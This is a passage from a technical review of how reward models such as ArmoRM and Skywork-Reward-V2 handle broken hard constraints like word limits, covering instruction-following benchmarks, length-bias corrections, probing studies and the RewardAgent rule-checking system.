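The Precise Instruction Following part of *RewardBench 2* is harder to pass by luck. It has 160 prompts from real chatbot users, each with an added constraint from Pyatkin and colleagues' IFBench. Only one of the four responses to each prompt meets the constraint, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. In one example, a user asks for the root meaning of politics, with an emoji at the end of every sentence. All four responses explain the Greek word *politikos* in much the same way, but only one ends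 every sentence with an emoji.

This was the weakest of the benchmark's six categories for every top model it lists, a group that does not include ArmoRM. These are some of the results:

| Model | Compliant answer found |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | 66.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge | 61.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a judge | 54.4% |
| Skywork, 8 billion (older version) | 42.5% |
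| INF-ORM, 70 billion | 41.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 as a judge | 41.9% |
| Skywork, 27 billion | 40.3% |

A score of 42% on this test is equivalent to about 68% on pairs, using the same conversion as for ArmoRM's result on stories. The older reward models therefore did only slightly better here than on Peng and colleagues' pairs. Size again made no clear difference. *RewardBench 2* reports training two reward models on the same data. The one with 8 billion parameters scored 44.4%, and the one with 70 billion scored 41.9%.

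Judges do much better with the right instructions. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave a language model 100 of these prompts with the correct answers, had it write a general guide to judging them, and then tested judges on the remaining 60. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the compliant answer 45.0% of the time without the guide, 56.7% when it wrote its own criteria for each prompt, and 76.1% with the guide. The guide did not contain the answers to the new prompts, so DeepSeek-V4-Flash must already have been able to check many of the rules it missed without the guide.

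Weaker judges gained less from guidance. Qwen3-8B rose from 30.0% to 42.8%, which suggests that it often still could not check the rule. The table in *Beyond Rubrics* also lists 89.89% for a small judge trained to use written criteria, but the average in the same row implies that the correct figure is 58.89%.

### Ranking several responses at once

In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier tests for covering too narrow a range of constraints, often relying on programs or language models for labels, and checking only whether a reward model can pick the best response. GRPO and similar training methods also depend on how the reward model ranks the other responses.

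Wen and colleagues selected 842 instructions from existing benchmarks and real use, averaging 5.4 constraints each. For each instruction, one of 16 language models wrote eight responses. Programs checked the constraints where a script was available, and two human annotators checked each of the rest. The researchers then removed responses that did not appear in any usable pair, leaving 6,011.

Two responses form a pair only if one is at least as good on every constraint and better on at least one. For example, suppose a prompt asks for five words in a gloomy mood, including "tide". Response A meets all three constraints, B fails only by being too cheerful, and C fails only by having six words. A ranks above both B and C, but B and C don't form a pair, because ranking them would require deciding whether mood matters more than word count.

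Wen and colleagues measure how well a model reproduces these rankings with Kendall's tau, which has a simple formula when there are no ties:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

If a reward model puts six of ten pairs in the right order and four in the wrong order, τ is 0.2. A perfect ranking has a τ of 1, a random one about 0, and a completely reversed one −1. Without ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ) / 2. Wen and colleagues use a version called tau-b, which adjusts for ties, so this formula converts their results into percentages only approximately.

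They also ran the same models on Peng and colleagues' IFBench and on the instruction-following part of *RewardBench 2*, which makes it possible to compare the three tests:

| Model | Peng and colleagues' IFBench | *RewardBench 2*, instruction following | IF-RewardBench, whole responses (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 25% | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash as a judge | 80.2% | 79.4% | 0.513 |
| GPT-5 mini as a judge | 75.7% | 71.3% | 0.456 |
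| DeepSeek-V3.2 as a judge | 67.8% | 68.1% | 0.288 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion | 62.8% | 64.4% | 0.133 |
| *RewardBench 2* team's reward model, 70 billion | 59.9% | 38.8% | 0.124 |
| InternLM2, 20 billion | 63.1% | 34.4% | 0.040 |

The best dedicated reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, has a τ of 0.133, so it ordered about 57% of the pairs correctly. It ranked first on *RewardBench 2*, but on Peng and colleagues' pairs it did no better than ArmoRM, a model about a year older. A high score on one of these tests therefore doesn't guarantee that a reward model will notice other kinds of broken rule.

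The general language models had an advantage because their prompt told them to put instruction following first, while the reward models received no such guidance. Part of the gap between 0.513 and 0.133 may therefore come from this difference in instructions rather than from a difference in ability to detect broken rules. It could be a large part, given how much a written guide helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

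Conflicts between instructions also lowered some scores. A system prompt contains the developer's instructions, which should take priority over the user's. On one set of prompts where the two often conflict, Skywork-Reward-V2 had a τ of −0.489, so it usually preferred the response that obeyed the user and disobeyed the developer. On ordinary single-turn requests, which are the closest to a request for a word list, its τ was 0.153, slightly better than its average.

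Wen and colleagues did not test ArmoRM, but it would probably do badly on their test. InternLM2-20B was barely better than chance at ranking whole responses there, even though it matched ArmoRM on Peng and colleagues' pairs and beat it on the IFEval pairs.

A reward model that ranks responses poorly may do limited harm when most responses follow most rules. In a separate experiment, judges chose the best of eight responses to each of 300 new instructions. The responses chosen by Skywork-Reward-V2 met 81.7% of the constraints on average, compared with 85.4% for those chosen by Gemini 3 Flash. But this difference could matter more in a task like the word lists, where one broken constraint can make the answer useless.

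### Checking each constraint separately

In IF-RewardBench's second task, a judge receives a list of the constraints and decides whether the response meets each one. The response's score is the share of constraints the judge marks as met. Gemini 3 Pro did best among the models, with a τ of 0.609, while people who had not helped build the dataset reached 0.755.

These figures are not comparable with Skywork-Reward-V2's 0.133. The list of constraints makes the task easier, and dedicated reward models could not attempt it because they only give an overall verdict on a response. The benefit of the list is clearer when the same language model does both tasks:

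| Judge | Whole responses (τ) | Constraint by constraint (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.513 | 0.572 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.456 | 0.519 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.288 | 0.395 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.048 | 0.181 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen2.5-72B improved the most when given a list of the constraints. Wen and colleagues suggest that the list helps because judges struggle to pick out the constraints from a complicated instruction.

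Judges were much better at recognizing met constraints than broken ones. Wen and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which for broken constraints combines the share of reported failures that are real with the share of real failures that the judge reports. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.68 on broken constraints and people scored 0.74, but Llama-3.3-70B scored only 0.34. Llama scored 0.845 on met constraints, but a judge that always answered "yes" would score about 0.85 because the responses met 74.6% of all constraints.

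Judges generally did better on numerical and format constraints than on style or on whether a response suited a particular situation, where they also fell furthest behind people. This is mildly encouraging for word counts, but these judges were language models that were shown the constraint and asked about it separately. The result is not evidence that a reward model's overall score reflects the word count.

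The judges performed worse when the list of constraints was longer and when stronger language models wrote the responses. Stronger models' responses differed less from one another, leaving less for a judge to detect. Judges will therefore have to improve as language models do to maintain their performance.

### Well-written responses that break the rules

Two of the benchmarks deliberately removed the pairs that matter most for creative work, those in which the better-written response breaks the rule. Wen and colleagues' annotators discarded a pair if the less compliant response was better in other ways, or if the two responses differed a lot in style or quality. These and other checks left 71.2% of the original pairs. For *RewardBench 2*, the researchers checked by hand that obeying the constraint had not made the chosen response worse. They also dropped the strictest constraints, such as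 starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet, because obeying them often spoiled the answer.

This filter makes sense for a benchmark that needs undisputed labels. *RewardBench 2* explains that it is not clear in advance whether a poor response that obeys a constraint is better than a good one that breaks it. But poets and puzzle writers often choose strict constraints, and the "Ab" stories that Dhuliawala and colleagues used would probably have failed the filter.

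A rough calculation shows how much the filtering could matter. On Peng and colleagues' pairs, the odds were 1.5 to 1 that ArmoRM scored the compliant response higher than one that broke a single constraint. Suppose the odds are 3 to 1 that it scores the more vivid of two word lists higher when both have the right number of words. If the vivid list has too many words, and the two effects combine as in the Bradley-Terry model, the odds become 3 / 1.5, or 2 to 1, in favour of the vivid list. ArmoRM would then score the compliant list higher only a third of the time, even though it does better than chance when the writing is equally good.

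The benchmarks also use mostly everyday requests, and their main results do not separate stories and poems from the rest. They count a miss by one word the same as a miss by a thousand, although a reward model may well score them differently. Anyone could test ArmoRM more directly on the word-list task by scoring a few thousand five-word lists, adding one to four words of similar quality to each, and scoring them again. The change in score would show whether and how much ArmoRM penalises each extra word, and the test would need no human labels.

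## Why a reward model can overlook a broken rule

Lanchantin and colleagues reported that ArmoRM did not penalise wrong word counts, but they did not investigate why. ArmoRM's training labels may contain too little information about rules, or a lower rating for instruction following may be outweighed by the other ratings. The backbone may not represent how many words a response has. The score may depend too much on length, or too little on the details of the prompt. Researchers have tested some of these explanations on ArmoRM and others only on different models.

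### Few labels isolate a rule

Training teaches a reward model to penalise a broken rule only if doing so reduces the loss, and the possible reduction is small when few examples depend on the rule. Suppose that in 5 of every 1,000 training pairs, the responses differ only in that one has the wrong number of words. A Bradley-Terry model that cannot tell the two apart gives each a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. Learning the rule would lower the average loss over all pairs by at most 0.005 × 0.69, or about 0.0035. If the longer response wins 60% of all pairs, learning only that tendency would lower the average loss by 0.020, nearly six times as much.

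The figure of 5 in 1,000 is invented because Wang and colleagues do not report how many of ArmoRM's training examples involve hard constraints. The true figure is probably lower, since two separately written responses nearly always differ in content and style as well. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) makes the related argument that if most of the better responses in a dataset are detailed, Bradley-Terry training can raise the weight of detail for every prompt, even those where it is irrelevant.

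ArmoRM's instruction-following head was trained on graded ratings instead of pairs. These have a different weakness, because a broken rule may lower a rating only slightly. Wang and colleagues describe UltraFeedback's ratings as having five levels. If the levels are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, they are 0.25 apart, and a rater who considers one extra word a minor fault would probably deduct no more than one level. GPT-4, which gave the ratings, also had to detect the fault. GPT-4o, a later model, chose the compliant response in only 54% of Peng and colleagues' pairs with one broken constraint. If GPT-4 detected a wrong word count 40% of the time and deducted one level each time, the average deduction would be 0.10. Regression on squared error predicts averages, so even a perfectly trained head would deduct only 0.10. The 40% is a guess, but counting the words in UltraFeedback's responses to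 prompts with a word limit would give a real figure.

There is better evidence about what reward models learn from human choices in general. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained a small reward model, built on Llama-3.2-1B, 25 times on different parts of the same data. Each pair appeared in 20 of the training sets and was missing from the other 5. This allowed them to calculate how much the model's success on a pair depended on having seen it:

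memorization = average probability of the human choice with the pair in training − average probability without it

If the two averages are 0.95 and 0.90, the model could mostly work out the answer from other pairs. If they are 0.95 and 0.30, it had to memorize that pair.

Verhoeven and colleagues studied reward models on two datasets of human choices, with about 58,000 and 137,000 pairs. The models mostly memorized pairs in which the user strongly preferred one response, although these should be the easiest to judge from general principles. The researchers would prefer that the models memorize close calls. For most users, choosing between a list of five words and an equally good list of six is a close call.

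The reward models also learned accidental features of the datasets. In one dataset, 21 language models had written the responses, and the reward models learned to favour the styles of particular models. In the other, the reward models memorized the preferences of users from a second wave of recruitment. On new pairs, they relied too heavily on length and complexity. The pairs they had to memorize included ones in which the user had preferred a very brief answer, sometimes a single word. A prompt that asks for five words calls for this kind of answer.

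The reward models also generalized well to "compliance", by which Verhoeven and colleagues mean going along with a request instead of refusing it, so a list of nine words would count as compliance. Their results show associations but do not prove what causes a score. They reached the same conclusions in a smaller version of the experiment with a larger Llama model, but they did not study word limits or test ArmoRM.

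### A lower rating can disappear in the sum

As the earlier three-head example showed, ArmoRM's final score can rise even when its instruction-following rating drops. The real coefficients from the synonyms prompt allow a more realistic calculation. The changes in the ratings below are invented, and show what could happen when four good extra words take a list over its limit:

| Head | Coefficient | Change in rating | Change in score |
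|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (UltraFeedback) | 0.079 | −0.25 | −0.020 |
| Verbosity (HelpSteer) | −0.109 | +0.05 | −0.005 |
| Code complexity | 0.199 | +0.08 | +0.016 |
| Other 16 heads combined | about 0.7 | +0.03 | +0.021 |
| Total | | | +0.012 |

The figure of 0.7 is based on the assumption that the gate itself gave verbosity little weight. Even though the instruction-following rating falls by a whole level, the score rises by 0.012. With β at 100, that means a probability of 0.77 that people would prefer the longer list. The instruction-following rating would have to fall by about 0.40 to cancel the gains. If the head deducted only 0.10, as in the calculation above, the broken rule would lower the score by less than 0.01.

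Anyone can check this explanation, because ArmoRM outputs all 19 ratings. But it cannot apply to every reward model. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model has no separate ratings to add up, and it did no better than ArmoRM on pairs with one broken constraint. Its single score is also a weighted sum, but of the numbers in a hidden state. A signal about a broken rule could get lost in that sum too, but this would be much harder to see because the numbers aren't labeled.

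### Counting words from one hidden state

Because ArmoRM's heads only compute weighted sums, an exact word count is surprisingly hard to reward, even if the hidden state contains the count. Suppose one of the numbers in that state is exactly n, the number of words in the response, and another is exactly c, the number that the prompt requests. A head could use them like this:

rating = a × n + b × c

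Two responses to the same prompt have the same c, so only a × n affects which one ranks higher. If a is positive, a nine-word response scores higher than a five-word one. If a is negative, the five-word response scores higher than the nine-word one, but a four-word response scores higher still. No choice of a and b gives the highest score to a response of exactly five words.

The gating network does not solve this, because it sets the same weights for every response to a prompt. It could make the score rise with length for one prompt and fall with length for another, but it could not make the score peak at five. The score can peak there only if the frozen backbone has already compared the two numbers and represented the result, for example as the distance |n − c|.

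No study in this literature has looked for such a comparison inside ArmoRM, but several have looked for information about length in ordinary language models. In *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025) had models summarize sentences, then trained a small neural network to predict each new token's position from the model's internal states. For Llama-2-7B, predictions from the second layer's attention output explained 99% of the variation in position (R² = 0.99). Predictions from the last layer's full output, the closest equivalent to what ArmoRM's heads use, explained between 85% and 92%.

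An R² of 0.90 is high but not precise enough for an exact count. If the positions had a standard deviation of 6 tokens, the typical error would be about 2 tokens. Moon and colleagues' network could also combine the numbers in more complicated ways than a linear head can. A rare word may also take two or three tokens, so a list of five unusual words can have as many tokens as a list of eight plain ones.

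A model can also encode a text's length without using it. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *LARFT* that the length of a finished response could easily be predicted from its last token's hidden state, from the second layer of Qwen2.5-7B onwards. Yet the same model scored only 53.8 out of 100 on a test of following length instructions. In the examples they give, training models only to count words changed their scores on that test by less than a point. Rewarding Qwen2.5-7B for the right length raised its score to 70.9, and combining that reward with the counting training raised it to 80.6. A reward model could likewise have a usable estimate of length in its hidden state but no training that connected that estimate to its score.

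Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, used linear probes, which are weighted sums like ArmoRM's heads, to predict how many tokens a model still had to write. When Llama-3.1-8B was counting down from a number, so that the prompt fixed the length, the average error was about 4 tokens. On school mathematics problems it was 37, compared with 70 for always guessing the median. Probes trained on counting tasks did not beat a median guess on ordinary text in any of 22 attempts. This evidence is indirect, because the probes predicted the number of tokens remaining rather than the number already written, but it suggests that a linear head fitted to one kind of text may estimate length poorly in another.

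Imprecise counting is a good explanation for why a reward model misses the difference between 500 words and 503, but a weaker one when the numbers are five and nine, because even a rough estimate should distinguish them. The model seems more likely to fail when it compares its count with the number in the prompt.

### Why correcting length bias does not teach a word limit

Length bias, the best-studied fault of reward models, could add to the problem by raising the scores of responses that exceed a word limit. It is a doubtful explanation for ArmoRM, which already has a verbosity correction and scored longer stories lower in Deshpande and colleagues' data. Fixing length bias may also not fix how reward models handle word limits.

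Removing the average correlation between score and length can turn a reward model that favours long responses into one that ignores length, which does not help when the prompt specifies a length. Suppose half the prompts ask for a list of five words and half ask for nine. A perfect reward model gives 1 to a list of the right length and 0 to any other. Five-word and nine-word lists then both average 0.5 across all prompts, so score and length are uncorrelated. They are also uncorrelated for a reward model that ignores length and gives every list 0.5.

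*One Bias After Another* (2026) compares a concise correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length and a wordy correct answer of about 477 words. It requires only that a reward model not prefer the incorrect answer because the correct one is wordy, and it cites findings that existing corrections for length bias often overcorrect. Its standard is sensible for factual questions, but when a prompt sets a word limit, an answer must also meet that limit to be correct.

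The simplest kind of correction changes the scores after the reward model has produced them. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate the average score at each length, using a regression that gives the most weight to responses of similar length, and subtract the difference:

corrected gap = (score A − score B) − (average score at A's length − average score at B's length)

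This correction requires no training and can adjust 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on one processor. Across 33 reward models, it raised RewardBench results by an average of 3.11 points, with changes ranging from −1.02 to +9.22. A fixed penalty of 0.001 per character raised results by 2.18 points. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes a similar correction in AlpacaEval 2, which fits a statistical model of the judge's preferences with length as one input, then removes the length term.

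Huang and colleagues assume that responses of different lengths are equally good on average. This assumption fails when a prompt asks for five words, and their correction doesn't depend on the prompt. The fixed penalty, for example, would favour the dull five-word list from the first section (30 characters) over the vivid nine-word list (78 characters) by 0.048, enough to reverse the gap of 0.034 in the earlier three-head example. But the penalty would be just as large if the prompt had asked for nine words, and it would also favour a four-word list over a five-word one.

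Other researchers change the training data. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) create counterfactual pairs, which vary either length or content while keeping the other roughly constant. Suppose a reward model prefers a long response A to a shorter response B. Kim and colleagues rewrite both responses at different lengths, keeping the content the same. If more than half of the new comparisons reverse the preference, they attribute the original preference to length bias. They then add a training pair that marks B as better than a version of A of about the same length. Other new pairs keep the length constant and make the content worse.

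They report that this reduces length bias and makes language models more concise. However, they sort responses into only five groups by length and treat responses in the same group as equally long. Lists of five and nine words would almost certainly both fall in the shortest group. Training would then lead the reward model to ignore the difference between them, even though it matters for the prompt.

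A third method gives length its own head and uses the prompt to decide how much it should count. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, calculate the score as follows:

score = quality + w × length reward

Separate heads produce the quality and the length reward from the response, and a third head sets w from the prompt. During training, extra loss terms push the length reward to correlate with the number of tokens and the quality rating not to. The method is called ALBM. Bu and colleagues compared it with an ordinary reward model, one trained on data balanced for length, and ODIN, an earlier design with separate heads for quality and length:

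| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Failures on length-neutral pairs | Failures on length-sensitive pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 64.2% | 19.5% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 46.6% | 30.5% |

In length-sensitive pairs, the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses suggest that length mattered to the person choosing. The balanced data and ODIN removed the correlation with length but lowered overall accuracy, because people sometimes have good reasons to prefer a longer answer. ALBM lost much less accuracy on length-sensitive pairs, though its overall gain over the ordinary model was only one point.

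Of these three methods, only ALBM takes the prompt into account, but it learns how much length should count rather than which length the prompt requests. The value of w is fixed for any one prompt, so the length part of the score can only rise or only fall as the response gets longer. A linear head has the same limitation with an exact count.

*Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (Cai et al., 2026) comes closest to addressing the problem. It adds training data that teaches a reward model both to avoid length bias and to follow length instructions, and it reports improvements in both across several models and datasets. This should help with word-count rules, but there is no reason to expect it to help with rules about commas or JSON, which would need their own training data.

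### Changing or removing the prompt

A reward model whose scores did not depend on the prompt could not enforce the prompt's rules. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested how much reward models for mathematics depend on the question. A language model averaged 64.4% on four mathematics tests, and 66.5% when a reward model chose the best of 16 solutions. With the question hidden from the reward model, the average was still 66.1%, so about four-fifths of the improvement remained when the reward model saw only the solutions.

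Replacing the numbers in a math question with random ones changed reward models' scores more than removing the question did. This shows that reward models can respond to a number in the prompt, but it doesn't necessarily mean they can check a word count. A math solution usually repeats the numbers from the question, so changing a number in the question creates a visible contradiction. A list of five words doesn't contain the number five, so the reward model has to count the words to detect a mismatch.

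ArmoRM's ratings depend strongly on the prompt's subject. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) scored HelpSteer2 responses, each under its own prompt and four random others. The random prompts lowered the rating from ArmoRM's HelpSteer helpfulness head by an average of 3.65 standard deviations. A response's own prompt produced the highest of the five ratings 99% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. A related prompt that asked for something else lowered the rating by only 1.90 standard deviations.

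The wrong prompt lowered ArmoRM's combined score by 2.3 standard deviations, less than it lowered the helpfulness head's score. Most of that difference comes from the unit of measurement rather than from the weighted sum hiding some of the mismatch. Differences between prompts account for 81% of the variation in the combined score, compared with 51% for the helpfulness head. Ranking responses to the same prompt depends on the spread among those responses, and measured against that spread, the wrong prompt lowered both scores by a little over 5 standard deviations.

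Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested paraphrased prompts, but not prompts with a changed number or format rule. Paraphrasing accounted for only about 2% of the variation in the helpfulness ratings, which is desirable because rewording a request should not change how good an answer is. But replacing "five" with "nine" changes a prompt's text even less than most paraphrases do, and it should reverse the ranking of a five-item list and a nine-item list. A reward model could pass every test with unrelated prompts by matching topics and still miss this change.

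*RMGAP* (2026) has a more suitable design. It keeps the same four responses to a prompt but rewrites the prompt so that a different response should score highest. The new prompts call for a style without naming it, but the same approach would work for word counts and formats.

### When a small miss deserves forgiveness

A reward model that scores overall preference need not penalise every broken rule heavily. Someone who asks for a 500-word story will probably prefer a very good one of 510 words to a mediocre one of exactly 500, so a model that scores the longer story higher is working correctly. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) similarly acknowledges that people often favour detailed answers for good reasons, and sometimes ask for them, so the right correlation between length and quality may not be zero.

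Zhang and colleagues' reward for length gives partial credit for a near miss, much like Rajendhran and colleagues' length factor, but it drops to zero at twice the requested length. With L words in the response and c words requested, it is:

length reward = max(0, 1 − |L − c| / c)

The story with 510 words gets 0.98. A list of six words instead of five gets 0.80, a list of nine gets 0.20, and a list of ten or more gets 0. By this standard, just four extra words are a serious miss when the list should have five.

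An overall preference score is a reasonable measure when a person will read the result and can easily tolerate a broken rule, but not when breaking the rule makes the result unusable. For example, a human reader would hardly notice one missing bracket in a character description written as JSON, but a program that tries to parse it will get an error, however good the prose is.

A reward model must also detect a broken rule before its score can allow for it. If the limit is 500 words and the model treats a 510-word story and a 5,000-word story the same way, it is right about the first only by coincidence, because its score doesn't balance the extra length against the quality of the writing. A score that did so should fall as the story gets further over the limit.

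### A test for the five-word failure

Adding words to five-word lists, as the previous section suggested, would show whether ArmoRM's score falls, but not why. A more useful test would also change the number in the prompt. A researcher could score each five-word list and its nine-word version twice: once with a prompt that asks for five words and once with a prompt that asks for nine. The important quantity is the match effect:

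match effect = (five-word rating − nine-word rating, when the prompt asks for five) − (five-word rating − nine-word rating, when the prompt asks for nine)

Any general preference for longer lists, or for the words in one of them, appears in both brackets and cancels out. If the five-word list gets 0.60 and the nine-word list 0.70 under both prompts, the match effect is zero, and the rating does not depend on whether the length is right. If the five-word list instead got 0.68 and the nine-word list 0.62 under the prompt for five words, the match effect would be 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.16.

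For ArmoRM, changing the prompt also changes the gate's weights, so the researcher should first calculate the match effect for each head and then for the final score with the weights held constant. If the heads show no effect, linear probes on the last token's hidden state could determine what information was available to them. The probes would need to learn from some lists and requested numbers and then work on others. The possible results point to different causes:

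| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The instruction-following head has a clear match effect, but the final score does not | The weighted sum |
| No head has a match effect, but a probe can tell whether a list has the requested length | The ratings that trained the heads |
| Probes can recover the number of words, but not whether it matches the request | The backbone does not compare the response with that detail of the prompt |
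| Probes cannot recover the number of words | Counting |
| The final score has a match effect, but extra words raise it by more under both prompts | Length bias, or real value in the extra words |

Repeating the last case with extra words that add nothing, such as repetitions, would help separate length bias from real value. If the backbone lacks the comparison, running the same probes on the original Llama-3 8B Instruct would show whether the information was there before preference training. If it was, the labels used to train ArmoRM's predecessor would be the likely cause of its loss.

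The backbone probably encodes a fair estimate of a response's length but only a weak signal of whether that length matches the request. Ordinary language models represent length quite well, while preference data does little to train them to compare it with a number in the prompt. ArmoRM's modest success on Peng and colleagues' pairs suggests that broken rules have some effect on its score, but those pairs include constraints on tone and content, which require no counting.

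## Selecting and training with ArmoRM, with and without rule checks

If ArmoRM's score barely reflects a broken rule, the obvious remedy is to check the rule separately. Two studies compare ArmoRM alone with a reward that does this. Peng and colleagues kept ArmoRM and added program checks to its score. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) replaces ArmoRM with a checklist for each prompt. Neither study is mainly about creative writing or reports separate results for stories or poems, but both cover rules that creative prompts often contain, such as lengths, required words and formats.

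### How RewardAgent checks a response

Peng and colleagues call their system RewardAgent. Its score for a response is a weighted sum:

score = λ × ArmoRM score + w₁ × check 1 + w₂ × check 2 + ...

They set λ and the other weights to 1. The checks come from two verifiers, one for rules and one for facts. A language model called the router reads the prompt and a short description of each verifier, then chooses which verifiers to run. It should choose the rule verifier if the prompt includes requirements such as a length or a keyword, and the fact verifier if the answer is likely to make claims about the world. A request for five story words needs only the rule verifier, while a 200-word biography of Mary Shelley needs both.

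The rule verifier works in three steps:

1. A language model lists the hard constraints that the prompt states explicitly. Its instructions tell it to ignore the quality of the answer and any unstated rules.
2. For each constraint, a language model writes a short Python function that takes the response and returns true or false. If the function crashes, the model sees the error message and writes a corrected version.
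3. The system runs the functions, counts each true as 1 and each false as 0, and takes the average.

The second step only repairs code that fails to run. A function that splits text at every hyphen would run without an error, but it would count "sea-glass" as two words and reject a correct five-word list that includes it.

The fact verifier looks for a point on which two responses contradict each other, gathers evidence from a search engine or the language model's own knowledge, and scores both responses.

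Peng and colleagues built two versions of RewardAgent. One uses GPT-4o mini for every step. The other uses the much smaller Llama-3 8B Instruct, with Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a programming model, for the rule verifier.

### How one failed check decides the ranking

Equal weights suggest that ArmoRM and the checks matter equally, but they don't. ArmoRM's scores for competing responses usually differ by a few hundredths, while a check score can range from 0 to 1. With plausible ArmoRM scores for the two word lists from the first section, RewardAgent's sum would be:

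| Response | ArmoRM score | Check score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five dull words | 0.14 | 1 | 1.14 |
| Nine vivid words | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 |

The vivid list would need an ArmoRM score above 1.14 to win, which is far outside the usual range.

The check score is an average, so one failure on a prompt with k hard constraints lowers the total by 1/k. With four constraints the drop is 0.25, still much larger than a typical gap between ArmoRM scores. An ArmoRM advantage of 0.05 could outweigh one failure only if the prompt had more than 20 hard constraints.

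In practice, RewardAgent ranks responses by compliance and uses ArmoRM to break ties. Dhuliawala and colleagues used the same priorities to compare their "Ab" stories. A researcher who wanted quality to count for more would have to raise λ. For an ArmoRM gap of 0.03 to balance one failure out of four, λ would need to be about 8.

Peng and colleagues say that other reward models could replace ArmoRM. The design allows this, but the weights would also need to change. The Skywork reward model that Nadaf tested had average score gaps of at least 4.5. With gaps that large, a check that adds at most 1 point would rarely change the order, and RewardAgent would behave much like Skywork alone.

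RewardAgent's sum also differs from the zeroing that Lanchantin and colleagues used. Under zeroing, two lists with the wrong number of words tie at zero, but RewardAgent still ranks them by ArmoRM score. This difference matters little when a good response is available. But in training, if every response to a prompt breaks its only rule, the one with the highest ArmoRM score becomes the preferred response. Discarding such prompts would avoid this.

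### How much the program check adds

On Peng and colleagues' 444 pairs, ArmoRM alone preferred the compliant response about 63% of the time. To find out what each verifier contributed, they replaced it with a single score from the same language model and measured accuracy again:

| Version of RewardAgent | With GPT-4o mini | With Llama and Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 75.5% | 66.9% |
| Plain score instead of the fact verifier | 73.6% | 65.8% |
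| Plain score instead of the rule verifier | 60.4% | 57.2% |
| Plain scores instead of both | 58.8% | 57.2% |
| Complete, with the right verifier always chosen | 77.5% | 68.5% |

The GPT-4o mini version's accuracy fell 15 points, to 60.4%, when the rule verifier was replaced, so asking a language model for a second opinion was no substitute for writing and running code. The second opinion may even have been slightly harmful, since ArmoRM scored higher alone, though a difference of that size on 444 pairs could be chance. GPT-4o mini was right on only about 56% of these pairs when it judged them alone. Its scores probably varied more than ArmoRM's, in which case they would have largely determined the sum.

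The last row of the table shows that the router's mistakes lower performance by about two points. A researcher who gives every prompt the same rule, as Lanchantin and colleagues did with their word lists, doesn't need a router. Peng and colleagues likewise suggest using the relevant verifier alone in well-defined settings.

The GPT-4o mini version improved more on ArmoRM when the rejected response broke one constraint (78.0% compared with 59.5%) than when it broke two (69.2% compared with 66.2%). The smaller version beat ArmoRM only on the pairs with one broken constraint, and was about two points worse on the others. A checker that misreads the rule or writes faulty code can override a correct preference from ArmoRM, because the check nearly always decides the ranking.

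Even the better version was wrong on about a quarter of the pairs. Some of those pairs depend on tone or content, which the Python functions were not meant to check.

### Choosing the best of 32 responses

Peng and colleagues then compared ArmoRM with the GPT-4o mini version of RewardAgent in best-of-n selection. Llama-3 8B Instruct wrote 32 responses to each IFEval prompt, and each reward system chose one. RewardAgent's choices followed the instructions more often than ArmoRM's, and always running the rule verifier improved them further. The same was true when GPT-4o wrote the responses, even though it is stronger than the model checking them. Peng and colleagues plot these results but don't give the percentages.

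A simple calculation shows why a check is so effective here. Suppose each response has a 40% chance of following the rule, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of eight responses follows it is:

1 − 0.6⁸ = 0.98

With 32 responses, about 13 would comply on average. A correct check would remove the other 19, and the response with the highest ArmoRM score among the 13 would be selected. The selected response would follow the rule almost every time. In practice, the responses' chances of complying aren't independent, because some prompts are hard enough that nearly all 32 responses fail.

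Without a rule check, generating more responses can make ArmoRM's choice worse. Frick and colleagues measured how often ArmoRM chose correctly from 1 to 32 candidates, averaged over five tests that included IFEval. With responses from Llama-3 8B Instruct, it chose correctly 57.6% of the time at the best number of candidates for each test and 53.7% of the time with all 32. For the other three language models, the fall was between 2 and 5 points. Choosing the best number after seeing the results slightly exaggerates the fall, but a larger pool is also more likely to contain a response with an undeserved high score, which best-of-n selection will pick.

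### Training on the responses that each reward chose

For their training experiment, Peng and colleagues started with zephyr-7b-sft-full, a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned only by imitating example answers. They had it write eight responses to each of 20,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, then used DPO to train it on pairs of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses. In a second set of experiments, they took the pairs from UltraFeedback's existing responses, which came from various language models, with four for each prompt. Both sets of experiments used the smaller version of RewardAgent.

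| Source of responses | Scored by | IFEval | CELLO | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | – | 43.3 | 51.5 | 5.2 |
| The model itself | ArmoRM | 52.7 | 58.1 | 6.0 |
| The model itself | RewardAgent | 58.2 | 65.7 | 6.1 |
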